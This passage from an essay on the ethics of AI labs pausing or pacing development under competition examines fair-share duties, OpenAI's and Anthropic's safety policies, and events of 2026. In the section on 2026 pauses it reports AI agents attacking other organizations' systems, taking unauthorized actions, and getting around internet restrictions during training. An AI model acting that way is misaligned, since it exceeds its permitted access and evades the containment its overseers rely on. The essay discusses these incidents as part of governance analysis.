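All of this concerns helping people, and it matters much less when the question is whether to harm them. Murphy limits his principle to the duty to promote other people's good, so it doesn't permit a factory to poison one well because its rivals each poison two. A factory that stops poisoning wells isn't taking up its rivals' slack, because it would have to stop even if it were the only factory. Reciprocity could in principle excuse the poisoning, but Hobbes's version protects people whose lives are in danger, not companies that are losing customers.

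| View | Research fund, if three of six developers refuse | Dangerous faults in a developer's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share only | Pay $100 million | Test for them |
| Take up the slack | Pay $200 million | Test for them |
| Only if others do | Pay nothing yet | Test for them, unless one's own life is at stake |

Much therefore depends on whether waiting counts as avoiding harm or as helping. When Alder tests its model for dangerous capabilities, it is protecting people from something it made. If it waited two more months after clean tests to give the whole field time for safety research, it would be contributing to a shared project, and Murphy's limit would apply. Suppose those two months would cost Alder $10 million if every developer waited, but $80 million if Birch kept selling its model. The limit would cap Alder's loss at $10 million, which it would reach in about a week, so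 it would owe about a week of extra waiting instead of two months.

If Birch skips two months of tests, Alder also can't compensate by waiting six months instead of four, because Birch's model would be just as dangerous. Alder would do more good by testing Birch's model once it is on sale, reporting any faults, and helping hospitals repair the software that the model might attack.

### Promises that depend on a rival

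Developers have written conditions about their rivals into their own policies. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

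This promise is unusual because it applies when the rival is careful. If OpenAI kept it, a careful leader would have one fewer competitor, and probably extra engineers, just when it most needed time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that care less about losing take fewer risks, and a company that expects to join the winner has less to lose.

But OpenAI decides which projects are careful and how close they are to AGI, so its leaders could avoid ever having to assist a rival by judging their rivals a little more harshly. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, did not repeat the promise. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This statement covers more situations than the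 charter's promise but commits OpenAI to much less.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities (the two danger levels OpenAI tracks) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out.

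The reasoning behind the clause works for some dangers but not others. If criminals can already get the same help from Birch's model, Alder protects hardly anyone by refusing to give it. But if the danger is that a model escapes human control, each extra model is another chance for that to happen, and Alder's safeguards are just as useful when Birch has none. OpenAI would have to make this distinction itself when judging whether the overall risk had meaningfully increased.

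Comparison with the rival is also a weak protection. If Birch's safeguards stop 20 percent of attacks and Alder's stop 90 percent, Alder could drop to 25 percent and still be more careful than Birch.

Even so, Alder couldn't use a clause like this to justify an early release. Birch hasn't released anything yet, and Alder has confirmed nothing about Birch's safeguards. Alder has also run only half of its own tests, so it can hardly prove that its safeguards are stronger.

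### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made a firmer promise. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

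Anthropic replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge to pause. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the July version of its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic cites a collective action problem. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

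Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it thinks every developer of AI that could replace a company's entire research staff should make a strong argument that even the most powerful states couldn't steal the system and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises only to complete ambitious research projects on security and several other measures. It won't commit to the industry-wide standards alone, but it has promised to follow them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

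This has some merit, because a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to admit it beforehand. Anthropic must now also publish Risk Reports explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and it aims to have outsiders review them. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to reinforce what had worked in the old policy and improve the rest.

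Critics answer that a safety promise is valuable mainly because it holds when keeping it becomes expensive. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made a similar complaint in May 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of protection by the time it reached the third, but it revised that promise before releasing Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had defined which capabilities would require the fourth level, though Obsolete found less detail than promised. The Next Web adds that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge, withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated slowdown, and then released the model anyway.

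Anthropic's timing is also hard to defend. Anthropic conceded in February, and again in July, that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It must have known in 2023 that rivals might not follow, and Hobbes argued that people can't withdraw from a pact because of a fear they already had when they made it. The comparison isn't exact, because the policy was a plan Anthropic had always meant to revise, not a pact. But other companies and legislators had relied on it as a model.

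According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Within six months, two companies had slowed down without that help.

### What companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the jobs case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behavior) on the latest models it meant to release.

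OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of this kind and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), restarted it on 28 August. The new monitoring continues to use extra computing power, equal to roughly 20 percent of what it takes to run the monitored models.

Anthropic also slowed down that summer, but because of its own accidents. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that it used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features.

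OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI later wrote that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

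KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, and that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, including about unauthorized behavior. Anthropic didn't follow, and on 9 November it announced two new models, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

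Three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic too would hold back, postponing its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as calling this "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

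InfoQ reports that Anthropic has also held back the general release of some new models because its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, aren't good enough yet. It limited its own staff's use of another model. It has moved dozens of technical employees from making models more capable to safety and security work, and plans to move more than 100 others.

As a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research immediately. Amodei thinks this is long enough to prevent the tightest loop, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends.

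Anthropic wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap between that and Anthropic's own 14 days is reasonable if pacing is a shared project, because waiting two weeks alone might set Anthropic back as much as waiting two months alongside every rival. But if people need 60 days to study a new model before they can safely use it this way, stopping after 14 exposes others to a danger that Anthropic has created, and Anthropic can't use Murphy's limit to excuse that.

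### Restraint and repair

A restaurant that has poisoned its customers has to clean its kitchen whatever the restaurant next door does, so closing for a week to do it isn't a sacrifice for the trade.

Both companies' summer pauses were mostly repair of this kind. Their models had got into other organizations' computers, and it would have been reckless to continue without fixing the cause. OpenAI says its August pause carried out a commitment to slow or stop work on any system it can't sufficiently safeguard. The commitment doesn't depend on what rivals do, which counts in OpenAI's favor, but the duty not to harm already requires this. The pause that began in September also followed an escape.

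OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to ordinary care. Its researchers found a problem before release, and the company acted on it. Alder would have to do the same if its last two months of tests revealed a serious fault. Late concerns can be serious enough to stop a release, as they were here, and Alder can't rule that out for its own model.

Anthropic's November delay is the clearest example of restraint, because Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted it. Some of the work the delay allows, such as protecting models from theft, also serves the company's interests. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's record that it sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

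The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it. A share price can move for many reasons, especially 11 days after a stock market debut, but investors didn't regard the announcement as a disaster. This is some evidence against the fear that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

### Whether rivals matched it

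A rival matches restraint if it holds back because another company did, not because of its own accidents. None of the pauses in 2026 clearly meets that standard. The two summer pauses came close together, but similar accidents are enough to explain both. On the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, OpenAI proposed common limits and mentioned its own September pause, but announced no new one. It did publish its commercially sensitive perplexity figures, which gives rivals something to compare but doesn't slow anyone down.

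Practices that don't stop work seem to spread more easily. According to The Free Press Journal, Altman revealed in September that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that its precautions are adequate, before training runs it expects to make a model much more capable. He hoped other companies would build on the idea. Two months later, Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments when training starts. InfoQ notes that he credited OpenAI with assessing its internal training since the summer. Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI here, though both companies could also have learned from their own recent accidents.

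OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone more than once, without waiting for a regulator, and both were still leading developers in December. The record therefore also doesn't support the claim that a company can't slow down alone. But their pauses were short or partial. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge concerned a pause that might last much longer, because it would end only when the company had adequate protections.

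### The case for pausing sooner

The effect of a lone pause depends on its length and on which developer is next. A leading developer that is eight weeks ahead and pauses for six is still in front. If it was only four weeks ahead, it falls two weeks behind the next developer, which may be almost as careful. The least careful developer takes the lead only if all the more careful ones ahead of it also pause, or if the pause lasts long enough for it to overtake them. Anthropic's warning is therefore much more convincing about a two-year pause than a two-month one.

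The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the companies are doing far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long each measure would postpone dangerous capabilities. His median estimate is that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone them by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can start in January with the improvements made in the meantime.

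| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They also measure only how long the danger is put off, not how much safer Anthropic's next model will be after six more weeks of security work. Still, they suggest that outsiders should pay more attention to the 14-day rule than to the delay that made the headlines.

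Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He wants to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last.

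Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from AI. But Lifland's plan has an advantage over many calls for agreement, because it has someone hold back first. Otherwise, every developer can keep offering to stop as soon as the others do. The American lead limits how long such a pause could last, and Amodei says that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With a six-month lead, the United States could pause for three months of talks and still be ahead when they ended, but with a two-month lead it couldn't.

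The plan suits a country better than a company. If every American developer paused, no careless American rival could take the lead, and Beijing would have reason to notice. If only Alder paused all its research, the signal to China would be weak and Birch would carry on. In Roussel and colleagues' model, self-interest favors holding back alone only if a catastrophe would be about nine times as bad as victory would be good. Someone convinced that superintelligence would probably kill everyone might well believe a catastrophe would be that bad, and might think a company should stop whether or not anyone noticed.

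### Waiting alone or offering a check

Alder's own decision is smaller because it concerns one set of tests with an end date. If Alder waits alone (option a), it can stay silent or announce its plan. If it makes the conditional promise with an outside check (option c) and Birch refuses, it can finish the tests anyway or release early.

The table uses invented probabilities that Birch will finish its tests in response to each of Alder's choices. Alder's payoffs are the same as in the earlier assurance game: 4 if both companies finish, 1 if both rush, and 0 if only Alder finishes. As before, each half-tested model has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident, while a fully tested model is assumed to have none.

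| Alder's choice | Chance that Birch finishes | Alder's expected payoff | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wait silently | 40% | 1.6 | 0.60% |
| (a) Announce the wait | 55% | 2.2 | 0.45% |
| (c) Offer a check and finish anyway | 70% | 2.8 | 0.30% |
| (c) Offer a check and release if Birch refuses | 70% | 3.1 | 0.60% |

The harsh version of (c) suits Alder best, because Birch can never pull ahead. But it is no safer for the public than waiting silently, and twice as risky as the version in which Alder finishes anyway.

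Under the harsh version, the threat of an early release might make Birch more likely to agree, but it would have to raise the chance that Birch finishes from 70 percent to more than 85 to get the risk below 0.3 percent. Even then, Alder would be pressuring Birch by threatening people who have no part in their dispute, like a factory that promises to keep its waste out of the river only if the factory upstream does too.

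Alder can put pressure on Birch in other ways. It can make an extra waiting period depend on Birch's answer, or offer safety techniques that it has no duty to share. It can also tell customers that it offered an outside check and that Birch refused.

If Alder will finish anyway, option (c) has all the advantages of (a), plus a better chance that Birch's model gets tested too. It also takes more work, since Alder has to find an inspector Birch will accept and keep the offer within antitrust law. And 70 percent may be far too hopeful. If the companies are really in a prisoner's dilemma, Birch will gain by rushing once it knows Alder will wait, and the offer may achieve little more than an announcement would. The offer would still show customers and legislators which company was willing to be inspected.
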